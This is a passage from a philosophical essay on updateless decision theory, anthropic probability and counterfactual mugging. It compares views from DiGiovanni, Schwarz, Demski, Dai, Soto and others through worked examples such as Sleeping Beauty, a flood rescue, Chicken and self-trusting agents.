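DiGiovanni accepts this and says the right choice depends on whether Beauty can commit herself on Sunday. If she can, she will see that the two bets together lose money and commit to taking only the first. If she can't, she will think tails twice as likely as heads when she wakes. Whether she took the first bet doesn't affect whether the second is a good one, so the certain loss doesn't show that taking the second was a mistake.

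A critic may ask in what sense Beauty accepts SIA if she would commit herself not to act on it. DiGiovanni answers that evidential decision theory ranks only the options an agent has. A commitment removes an option, and Beauty uses her updated beliefs whenever she still has a decision to make. Another critic may hold, as a basic principle, that every choice should be best according to some prior. DiGiovanni can't refute that, but points out that the bets then add nothing to the principle.

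It is also unclear why the loss should count against Beauty's beliefs. If she followed causal decision theory, she would count only one waking's winnings, value the second bet at ⅓ × (−$19) + ⅔ × $6 = −$2.33, and refuse it. Her credence of 2/3 would therefore be an error only if she followed evidential rather than causal decision theory. For altruists, the answer could also depend on whether they care about what others in their position win. DiGiovanni finds it bizarre to adjust an estimate of how a coin landed to fit one's theory of choice or concern for other people. *How to not do decision theory backwards* (DiGiovanni, 2026) has a comic example of this reasoning, in which a man feels strongly that he should play a dice game whose odds he can't work out, and therefore gives a higher probability to the outcomes in which he wins.

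There are also grounds for anthropic updating that have nothing to do with bets. DiGiovanni splits the probability that I observe x in world w into two factors:

P(I observe x | w) = P(I exist | w) × (number in w who observe x) / (number of observers in w)

The fraction treats me as equally likely to be any of the observers in w. If I was bound to exist in any world with suitable conditions, the first factor, my chance of existing, is 1 and the formula gives SSA. If that chance was proportional to the number of observers, the number cancels and the formula favours worlds in proportion to how many people observe x, as SIA does. Someone could reject these steps, perhaps because I could never have been anyone else, but that objection is to a claim about existence and doesn't depend on who loses money.

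Refusing to update can also lead someone to depart from the best plan. In an example that DiGiovanni adapts from Carlsmith, a fair coin decides whether one of ten people, picked at random, gets a red jacket or all ten do. Everyone in red can take a bet that wins, say, $5 if the coin landed heads and costs $1 if it landed tails. Before the toss, a plan to accept is worth 0.05 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.25 to each person. Someone in red who cares only about her own money will accept if she doesn't treat the jacket as evidence, because she then values the bet at 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = $2. If she updates, she thinks tails ten times as likely as heads and refuses. She would also refuse without updating if she cared equally about all ten people and was sure that they would all decide alike, so whether updating helps depends on her values.

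These arguments justify the belief better than the choice. In the flood alarm, officials who update by SIA and count every boat go south when 30 people are waiting in the north, and save an expected 12 people when they could have saved 18. Under DiGiovanni's distinction, they should agree on a better rule if they get the chance. If they don't get it, each of them can go south and consider the choice right, even though six more people die on average.

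### Plans that nobody is in a position to choose

Beauty's later choice differed from her best plan because she updated on waking. An agent's plan and later choices can also conflict when the agent learns nothing relevant in between. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz shows this by extending a game from the philosopher Arif Ahmed.

At the first stage, you face two boxes. The transparent one is empty, and the opaque one contains $100 if a predictor foresaw that you would take only that box. You can take one box or both, or toss a fair coin to decide. The predictor always foresees your choice, but not how your coin will land. At the second stage, before anyone opens the opaque box, you bet on whether the prediction about your boxes was accurate. A bet on "accurate" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "inaccurate" wins $75 or loses $25.

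| Plan | If the predictor expected one box | If the predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "accurate" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "inaccurate" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "accurate" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "inaccurate" | $175 | −$25 |
| Toss, bet "accurate" | $75 on average | −$25 on average |
| Toss, bet "inaccurate" | $125 on average | $25 on average |

Schwarz holds that a causal decision theorist can rationally choose an option only if it still looks best once she supposes that she will choose it. Suppose she could choose a whole plan and settled on the top row. The predictor would have expected her to take one box, so she would do better to take both and bet "inaccurate", for $175. But if she settled on that plan, the predictor would have expected her to take both boxes, and she would prefer to take one. Only the bottom row meets Schwarz's condition,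 because if she tosses, each prediction is equally likely, the plan is worth $75, and no other plan is worth more.

On one reading, dynamic consistency means that an agent can rationally carry out, step by step, any plan that it would be rational to choose. The game is a counterexample. If the agent makes the choices one at a time, she can take one box and be confident that the prediction was accurate. She will then bet that it was and collect $125. Taking both boxes would get her only $25, since she would still bet "accurate" afterwards. Schwarz thinks she should choose the best stable option at each stage, so she takes one box and never carries out the plan to toss.

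Another reading ignores what she could rationally choose. It requires only that if a plan has the highest expected utility, each of its acts does too, once she has done the earlier ones. Schwarz rejects this as well. Suppose she expects to take one box. The plan with the highest expected utility is then to take both and bet "inaccurate", for $175, but only while she believes she won't follow it. If she does take both, she concludes that the predictor foresaw it and no longer wants to bet "inaccurate".

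Schwarz's earlier post, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, attributes the conflict to what an agent can control. Comparing whole plans makes sense for someone who can settle both acts at once, but an agent who acts in stages controls only her present act and should treat her later acts like those of another person. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players would be better off if both cooperated, but neither can bring that about alone, so the better outcome doesn't show that either player chose wrongly.

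In Schwarz's game, someone who controls both stages does worse, earning $75 on average instead of $125, because the predictor responds to the kind of choice she has. So we can't assume that choosing whole plans is always better. But the example gives Boris only limited support. An evidential decision theorist would value the top plan at $125, adopt it, and carry it out without conflict. The trouble comes from how causal decision theory treats predictions, and Schwarz deliberately sets aside cases in which relevant news arrives between the choices. The example does undermine the assumption that an agent must be irrational whenever her choices together form a plan she would not have chosen.

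### Is the average a fair test?

Boris's critics can argue, without appealing to consistency, that officials who stay at home save more people on average. Chris Leong supports updateless choice but thinks this argument is circular. It is meant to show that Boris should consider what would have happened after tails, but the average already includes the hundred lives after tails, and the two sides disagree about whether those lives should count.

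In a discussion with Leong, a defender of paying replied that people who are working out how to make decisions aren't yet facing Omega. For them, the coin could still land either way, so they can average over both results without assuming anything in dispute. Leong granted this for future muggings but wanted a reason to pay in the one you are already facing. The defender also argued, rightly, that looking only at the actual result assumes the opposite answer. Boris is being circular too if he cites the ten people he will save as proof that updating works better.

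Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue more generally in *Winning isn't enough* that we can't choose a decision theory by asking which one performs best, because the theories disagree about what counts as performing well under uncertainty. We also need principles that we accept for other reasons. An official needs such a principle whether or not they give weight to the tails world.

### A gain whichever way the coin lands

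Leong and cousin_it devised a symmetrical mugging, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, to avoid the dispute about averages by using a case in which one policy does better after either result. Omega tosses a coin, tells you the result, and asks for $100. Whichever way the coin landed, Omega gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid after the other result.

| Policy | You end with, after heads | You end with, after tails |
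|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Someone who always pays ends with $9,900 and someone who never pays ends with nothing, so you can see who does better without caring about the other result. But a person might also pay after one result and refuse after the other. After heads, the person who does best is one who refuses now but would have paid after tails. Refusing now leaves her $100 richer whatever she would have done after tails. Her two possible versions are like two prisoners, each of whom gains by defecting whatever the other does.

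One reader argued that the symmetrical game does not support paying in the original mugging. In that game, you would probably make the same choice after heads as after tails, so paying now is evidence that Omega has $10,000 for you in the actual world. A purely self-interested evidential decision theorist who has updated on heads will pay if doing so raises the probability of that reward by more than one percentage point. In the original mugging, she knows there is no reward, so she can refuse without inconsistency.

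Leong agreed that paying in one game doesn't commit you to paying in the other, but thought the symmetrical game still refutes a defense of refusing, the principle that once you know how the coin landed, you can ignore what you would have done if it had landed the other way. To weaken the link between the two decisions, Leong suggested having Omega ask for $200 after tails. Someone who always pays would then end up with $9,900 or $9,800, but could no longer assume that she would make the same decision after heads as after tails.

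A causal decision theorist will say that Omega is just rewarding a disposition. As Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* puts this reply for Newcomb's problem, Omega has chosen to reward people disposed to act irrationally, but the box is already full or empty, so leaving money behind gains nothing. A different Omega that rewarded refusing to pay would instead enrich the people who never pay. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, argues that for almost any two theories there are cases in which one does better on average, and describes a series of choices in which evidential decision theory predictably does worse than causal decision theory. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, also denies that evidential decision theorists' winnings in Newcomb problems vindicate their theory, because their success doesn't generalise.

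This reply shows that the $9,900 doesn't prove that paying is rational. But it doesn't restore the principle that Leong attacked, because someone who ignores her other response can end up poorer, by her own count, in the world she is actually in. That loss doesn't depend on taking an average.

### People who were never in danger

In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Abram Demski draws a distinction that applies to these two games. In an "all-upside" case, an agent who makes the updateless choice benefits in the situation she is actually in. Demski's example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem in which the agent can work out what the predictor has predicted. In a "mixed-upside" case, such as the original mugging, the gains go to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes are real, so whether the choice is good depends entirely on her prior. Demski suggests that the two kinds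 of case may need different methods, with firm guarantees for the first and some compromise for the second.

Not everyone accepted the distinction. One reader thought that the gains go to a different possible self in both kinds of case. Another argued that any theory on which agents refuse to pay will soon disappear, because agents who can rewrite themselves will abandon it. That is a reason to expect updateless agents in the future, but Boris has had no chance to rewrite himself. DiGiovanni gave a similar answer to a reader who found it strange that updating could be correct if almost nobody ended up doing it. Most of the agents who didn't update would follow a prior because a predecessor had bound them to it, but nobody has bound DiGiovanni to one.

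An official who cares only about actual people can still want to be someone who always forgoes the symmetrical rescue, which makes it an all-upside case. The original rescue is mixed-upside, because if the official forgoes it after heads, ten actual people die and no actual person is saved.

Impartiality between people doesn't require Boris to count the hundred. The best case for counting them appeals to the interests of real people and not just to an official's plan. If none of the 110 people knew beforehand which group they were in, each would want Boris to stay, because each would face a 4.5 per cent risk of death if he stayed and a 45 per cent risk if he went out. But after heads, a hundred of those people are safe whatever Boris does, and the other ten want him to come. An impartial person gives equal weight to everyone whom the choice can affect. To give weight to deaths that would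 have happened, Boris has to extend his concern from other people to other ways the world could have gone. DiGiovanni declines to do this, on the ground that "the real world has its own problems to fix".

The answer can change if the predictor plays the same game elsewhere. Suppose a second town has its own coin, its own people at risk, and an official who reasons exactly as Boris does. Boris hasn't heard how that coin landed. If he treats his own decision as a sign of his colleague's, then given that he stays at home, the expected number of survivors is 50 in the other town and none in his own. Given that he goes out, it is five in the other town and ten in his own, or 15 in all. An impartial evidential decision theorist who has updated on everything he knows will therefore stay, for the sake of people who may really be in danger. A causal decision theorist will go out, since nothing he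 does now affects the other town. If Boris is sure that the game happens only once, he can go out without miscounting the people at risk.

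## From which earlier standpoint, and with whose values, should a plan be judged?

If Boris decides to count the hundred people after all and do what was best as of the evening, he has to say which part of the evening he means, because people can learn things before a coin toss as well as after it.

Suppose the predictor has two coins. The first lands heads 95 per cent of the time and the second 5 per cent. At six o'clock nobody knows which coin it will use, and each is equally likely. At nine it announces that it will use the first coin, which it then tosses overnight. As before, ten people need the official after heads, and only the predictor can save the hundred after tails. But the predictor now forecasts what she would do with each coin. After tails, it will certainly save the hundred if she would forgo the rescue whichever coin was used, and will save them with probability one half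 if she would forgo it with only one of the coins.

| When the official would forgo the rescue | Expected lives saved, as of six | Expected lives saved, as of nine |
|---|---|---|
| With either coin | 50 | 5 |
| Only with the tails-heavy coin | 29.75 | 12 |
| Only with the heads-heavy coin | 25.25 | 2.5 |
| Never | 5 | 9.5 |

As of six, the official should stay at home after heads whichever coin the predictor uses, but as of nine, she should go out. Both columns rank the plans by their outcomes alone, so the outcome-only view gives Boris no basis for choosing between them. If he picks nine because that was Ada's last chance to bind herself, he lets the timing of her choices determine which plan is better. If he picks six, someone can ask why he doesn't pick five instead.

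The conflict disappears if the predictor considers only what the official would do with the coin actually in use. Judged at six, forgoing the rescue only with the tails-heavy coin would then save an expected 52.25 people, compared with 50 for forgoing it with either coin. So at six Ada would already plan to go out if the predictor announced the heads-heavy coin.

The best plan uses a piece of information exactly when Omega's forecast uses it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates this with a mugging that costs $10 after heads and pays $100 after tails. The coin has an unknown bias, and Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. Paying is worthwhile as long as the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses she saw, she should use them to estimate the bias. If she starts out treating every bias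 as equally likely, ten heads in a row raise her estimate of the chance of heads to 11/12, which is above 10/11, so she should refuse. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses she might have seen, she should ignore them and pay.

One proposal in the LessWrong debate, which fits this result, is that an agent should set aside only what distinguishes her from the other possible versions of herself with whom she has to coordinate. In the original mugging that is only the result of the toss, while in the case of the two coins it also includes which coin the predictor chose. Boris then needs to know whose decisions the forecast covers, and those versions of him must share some state of knowledge, but he doesn't need to pick an hour.

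Judging a plan from a fixed moment can have odd results. In a comment under *Can you control the past?*, two causal decision theorists talk and adopt a better theory. But they leave the extra $1,000 in Newcomb's problem only if Omega made its prediction after they talked, so their winnings depend on when they had the conversation.

### Lives, copies and selfishness

A plan's value also depends on what the agent wants, which can change between the evening and the morning. An official who wants as many people as possible to survive has the same goal before the toss, after heads and after tails, though she may disagree with her earlier self about which probabilities to use. Selfish people can't always share a plan, because "me" refers to a different person for each of them.

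In a discussion under *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai illustrates this with an egoist who is about to be copied. One of the two copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist could turn out to be either copy, so she wants the chooser to pick the two units for the other. Once the copies exist, the chooser takes the one unit for itself. The egoist would therefore turn herself into a different kind of agent before the copying if she could.

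Dai considers three ways to design a selfish agent.

| Design | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| It values only what it perceives | It would want to change itself, as the egoist does |
| It has a fixed goal that includes a detailed description of one individual | People aren't born with such a description of themselves |
| It cares about everyone at first, and stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observations | It would want to change itself |

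The agents in the top and bottom rows refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. An AI like the one in the bottom row would want to freeze its present values. A person might instead decide that it was a mistake to let observations change her values, and go back to the ones she had before. But if she goes back to the values she had before her first observation, she is no longer selfish at all. Boris had the same problem with the hours of the evening, except that his concerned probabilities instead of values.

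One reader argued that a selfish agent doesn't need a description of herself, only a way to point to whoever is doing the thinking. A memory address works similarly, referring to the right data as long as nobody moves it to another computer. That may explain how people can be selfish, but it doesn't help with copying, since each copy then points to itself. Dai later clarified that an updateless agent can care more about some of its copies than others, as long as it fixes those weights once and doesn't revise them when it learns which copy it is.

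### Can different values replace updating?

If values can be as selfish as one likes, someone can follow an updateless theory and still refuse to pay. Fallenstein's post on SUDT, the simple updateless theory, used only two outcomes, a good future and a destroyed world. A reader of the post showed how someone could refuse by splitting each outcome in two, according to whether the chooser lives in the world where it happens.

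In Fallenstein's mugging, the coin had a 1/1000 chance of heads and has landed heads. Choosing H saves the chooser's own world, and a policy of choosing T would have saved the world after tails. Suppose the utility is 1 if the chooser's world has a good future, −1 if it is destroyed, and 0 for anything that happens in a world where she never has to choose. Using the prior probabilities, H is worth 1/1000 and T is worth −1/1000. SUDT therefore recommends H, although the chooser hasn't updated on anything.

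Fallenstein replied that someone's values are part of the decision problem, and that a decision theory shouldn't be used to correct them. If a person really doesn't care about a good future unless she is in it, she should choose H. But the theory still matters, because a completely selfless person who follows it will choose T, although she would choose H if she updated.

Fallenstein agreed that the reader's utility function raises a harder problem, because anyone can redescribe updating as indifference to worlds she isn't in. Fallenstein gave two reasons against adopting such values merely to save the intuition that one should update. First, Fallenstein would still care what happened in the real world even as an l-zombie who could influence it. Second, such values have the flaw already seen in pseudo-Bayesian decision theory, where the utility of worlds without the chooser can affect her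 decision, although nothing in ordinary updating corresponds to that utility.

The reader later conceded that most people care a little about other worlds. Suppose the chooser values a good world over a destroyed one by G if it is her own world and by g if it is another. She should then choose H only if G is more than 999 times g. Dai proposed a similar compromise and tested it with a mugging that has a $101 reward and a $100 cost. A fully updateless agent pays, because the plan gains 50 cents on average. Someone who gives the other world a weight of w, compared with 1 for her own, pays only if 101w is greater than 100, so she refuses if she discounts the other world by even one per cent. In the original mugging, which has a $10,000 reward, she pays unless w is below 0.01.

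Boris's threshold is 0.1, because the plan trades ten lives for a hundred. He can therefore think the people in the tails world matter much less than those in front of him and still stay at home. But discounting brings back some of the old conflict. In the evening, Ada doesn't know which world she is in, so she gives both the same weight. If she expects to discount the other world by more than nine-tenths in the morning, she will want to lock the boathouse.

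Dai also suggested that a person's values might have two parts, a concern for herself that changes with what she observes and a concern for others that does not. An official with such values could use the evening's probabilities when weighing the villagers' lives and the morning's when weighing her own bonus. Dai felt forced to consider this possibility but did not offer it as a solution.

### A coin made of mathematics

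Even an official who cares only about the number of survivors needs probabilities, and these are hardest to find when a mathematical fact replaces the coin. In a logical counterfactual mugging, Omega asks the agent for $100 if a distant digit of pi is even. If the digit is odd, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid had it been even. By the time Omega asks, the agent has calculated the digit and knows that it is even.

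*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument for paying. In its example, an AI that can't calculate the digit has to write a successor that can. The successor will face the mugging, and the AI will receive the winnings. The AI must decide only whether the successor should pay. If it thinks that odd and even are equally likely, writing a successor that pays amounts to a bet that wins $10,000 or loses $100 with equal probability, so it writes one. An agent that never wants to rewrite itself would therefore have to keep its original probabilities for mathematical statements forever. It would go on caring about worlds that it has proved impossible, even when the proof is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

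A reader objected that the problem isn't well defined. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done if she had checked and found it even, but a correct check would have shown that it was odd. In ordinary logic a false premise implies every conclusion, so "if the digit were even, she would pay" and "if the digit were even, she would refuse" are both true. Another reader suggested that Omega use whichever of the two statements has the shorter proof. But if the digit's value has a very short proof, Omega may fail to connect the premise with the agent's way of deciding, and she would lose the reward through no fault of her own.

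People disagree about whether ignorance of mathematics differs from other ignorance. One reader imagined a safe that opens to anyone who can solve a certain equation, so that not knowing what is in the safe seems much the same as not knowing the solution. Another replied that an agent who makes an ordinary observation learns only which possible world she is in, whereas one who makes a mathematical discovery learns something about all of them, which changes the value of every plan. That reader concluded that the agent shouldn't pay.

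There is also no obvious prior to return to. Demski and colleagues work with logical induction, a method that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. They call such an agent's prior "terrible" because its first probabilities, set before it has had time to think, can be almost anything. It is also unclear what such an agent observes, since its beliefs change while it thinks, even if nothing new arrives from outside. They treat the agent's complete list of beliefs as the observation, but a statement that describes the whole list is always too long to be among those the agent has so far considered. They describe an unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat that gets around this by treating each change in the beliefs as if the agent had learned the next day's list. They still don't have a satisfactory updateless theory for mathematical facts.

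Some people would let agents update on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent has no reason to avoid thinking, and loses money only in logical muggings, which may be very rare. Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on this problem, doubts that one can sharply separate the two kinds of information. He also points out that other agents may exploit someone who updates on what she works out about them.

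### Learning against commitment

Soto thinks the difficulty is general. An agent benefits from letting her actions depend on what she learns, because she can then respond to her situation. But doing so also gives power to anyone who can foresee her response.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers race toward each other, and each would rather the other swerved. Suppose one driver plans to watch her opponent and swerve only if he doesn't. If he knows this, he drives straight and she has to swerve. She would have done better to commit to driving straight, whatever he did, before she learned anything about him. But if both drivers reason this way, both commit early and they crash. Even thinking about what the opponent will do can count as learning too much, so each driver has a motive to commit after very little thought.

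Soto argues that it doesn't help an agent to learn everything and then decide what to use. If the agent's decision depends on what she has learned, an opponent can exploit it in the same way, and if it doesn't, she might as well have ignored the information. An exception is an agent who knows exactly when a fact will be useful. If the only use for a digit of pi is to answer a question on a quiz show, she can plan to calculate it there and ignore it everywhere else. But an agent usually can't foresee when she will need a fact.

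Yudkowsky replied that learning can't hurt an updateless agent, because she responds to news as her earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepted this account, but answered that the earlier self still has to decide in advance which actions should depend on which facts, and may decide badly. Agents who start from different priors may also adopt plans that clash. Another reader suggested that a driver whose opponent has committed to going straight should also go straight just often enough to make him regret the commitment. Soto asked why the opponent should accept the driver's idea of fairness, since he might have committed to punishing anyone who tried this.

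Soto's argument shows that "follow the best plan by your prior" can be dangerous advice for someone whose prior is poor, and that she can't tell it is poor by consulting it. It doesn't show that updating is better. The danger is small against a predictor with a fixed and known rule, like the one Boris faces, but in a dispute with another planner, a badly chosen early standpoint could be worse than none.

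### Changing the prior without updating

Macé, Clifton and Kollin's *Open-minded updatelessness* proposes a way for an agent to learn from some discoveries without giving up the prior standpoint. These discoveries are possibilities she had never thought of, as opposed to ones she considered unlikely. When such a possibility occurs to her, she asks what prior she should have started with if she had been aware of it. She then follows the plan that is best by that prior, among those that fit what she has already done.

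In their example, a driver plays Chicken against a predictor who moves first and foresees how she will respond. She gets 0 if he swerves and she drives on, −1 if she swerves after he drives on, and −10 if they crash. Her best plan seems to be to drive on whatever he does, because he will foresee this and swerve. But then she sees him drive on, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors are crazy and never swerve. If she should have given crazy predictors a prior probability of p, planning to drive on is worth −10p and planning to swerve is worth −1, so she should swerve if p is greater than 1/10.

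This is still different from updating. If p is 1/20, the open-minded driver keeps going and crashes, even though she can work out that this predictor is crazy, since a normal one would have swerved. An updateful driver would swerve. The open-minded driver does avoid crashing merely because she once overlooked a possibility.

Her willingness to reconsider lets opponents exploit her. If p is greater than 1/10, a normal predictor can drive on just to make her think of crazy predictors, and she will swerve. She could prevent this by refusing to reconsider whenever an opponent might exploit it, but she would then follow a plan she now thinks was never the best. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always avoid both problems, and they would rather risk exploitation. A critic argued that the driver should have allowed from the start for possibilities she hadn't thought of. That might make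 her more cautious, but she still has to decide what to do once she thinks of a specific possibility.

The proposal doesn't specify p. Under one popular rule, new possibilities shouldn't change the relative probabilities of old ones, but that doesn't help this driver, who had only considered normal predictors. In a comment under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the proposal's creators adds that an agent may also revise her prior after reflecting on how to choose priors, and might settle on an objective one. She may then judge a plan by probabilities that nobody ever held. That is an advantage for Boris, who never held the evening's probabilities either, but it means he can't find the right standpoint by asking what anyone believed at six or at nine.

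Demski supports changing the prior for a different reason. In the opening case of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Omega returns a week after a counterfactual mugging and asks for money again because of the same coin toss. The original prior still gives heads and tails equal probability, so the agent should pay again. If Omega returns every week, she pays every week, though she has long known the result. Demski's short LessWrong summary, also called *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, grants that updateless theories work well in well-defined problems that had a high prior probability, but says that in some senses they don't learn.

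In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski turns this into a definite rule. The agent divides her prior into hypotheses and treats them like parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, she updates as usual. Otherwise she chooses the policy that maximises the product of their gains compared with updating, which is John Nash's solution to bargaining problems.

Boris's choice under this rule depends on how he divides the prior. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, forgoing the rescue loses ten lives under heads and gains nothing there, so there is no deal and he goes out. If "the coin is fair" is a single hypothesis that covers both results, forgoing the rescue gains 45 expected lives, and he stays. In the symmetrical rescue, where the predictor rewards the official after either result, always staying gains 90 lives under both heads and tails, so he stays even if he treats them as separate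 hypotheses. The rule therefore handles cases in which every hypothesis gains, but in the original rescue the result depends mainly on what counts as one hypothesis.

### Agents that trust their successors

A plan seems defective if the agent would later want to change it, so asking which agents endorse their own future choices might identify the right standpoint. In Demski and colleagues' formal treatment, an agent at one moment trusts an agent at another if she wouldn't prefer to modify it, given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if earlier versions of an agent trust later versions, so that the properties persist over time. An agent who follows causal decision theory fails this test in Newcomb's problem, because she would rather have a successor who takes one box.

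Their simplest theorem is about an agent who chooses a complete mapping from observations to actions, as in the later version of Dai's theory. They assume that a policy's value depends only on its outward behaviour, so nobody rewards or punishes the agent for rewriting herself. Every policy that involves self-modification then has the same expected utility as another that behaves identically without it. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify herself, although she may be indifferent. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because one calculation fixes every choice in advance and the agent never has to trust a decision she can't foresee.

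Dai's original theory, which chooses one response at a time, is more realistic but can get stuck with a worse policy. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets her first choice before making the second. She gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and otherwise nothing. When she learns that it is her second turn, she prefers red if she thinks the chance that she pressed green the first time is below one third. Such an agent may want to change herself into one who chooses complete policies. Demski and colleagues first exclude these cases by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, she also judges each of its actions to be at least as good as hers. The theorem then follows, but they admit that this nearly assumes what they want to prove.

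Their main result replaces that assumption with five others:

- A self-modification has the same value as an action that looks identical from outside, given that the agent would already respond in the way the modification enforces.
- Each self-modification changes exactly one response, and can't enforce a further self-modification.
- The agent expects a future choice of the best action to do at least as well as the best action she could name now.
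- She expects her best response to one observation to remain best when she coordinates it with her response to another.
- She knows that she will follow the theory, though not which actions it will select.

Under these conditions she doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying action. She trusts her later self because she knows how it will decide, even without knowing what it will do. A variant in their appendix reaches the same conclusion with slightly different assumptions about coordination. They present all the proofs as sketches and regard the assumption about future choices as too strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

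Even if later work removes these restrictions, Boris can't use this kind of trust to decide which standpoint to plan from. Every theorem takes the agent's prior as fixed and applies to any prior that meets the assumptions, including a foolish one. An official can endorse all her later choices whether she plans with the probabilities she had at six o'clock or those she had at nine.
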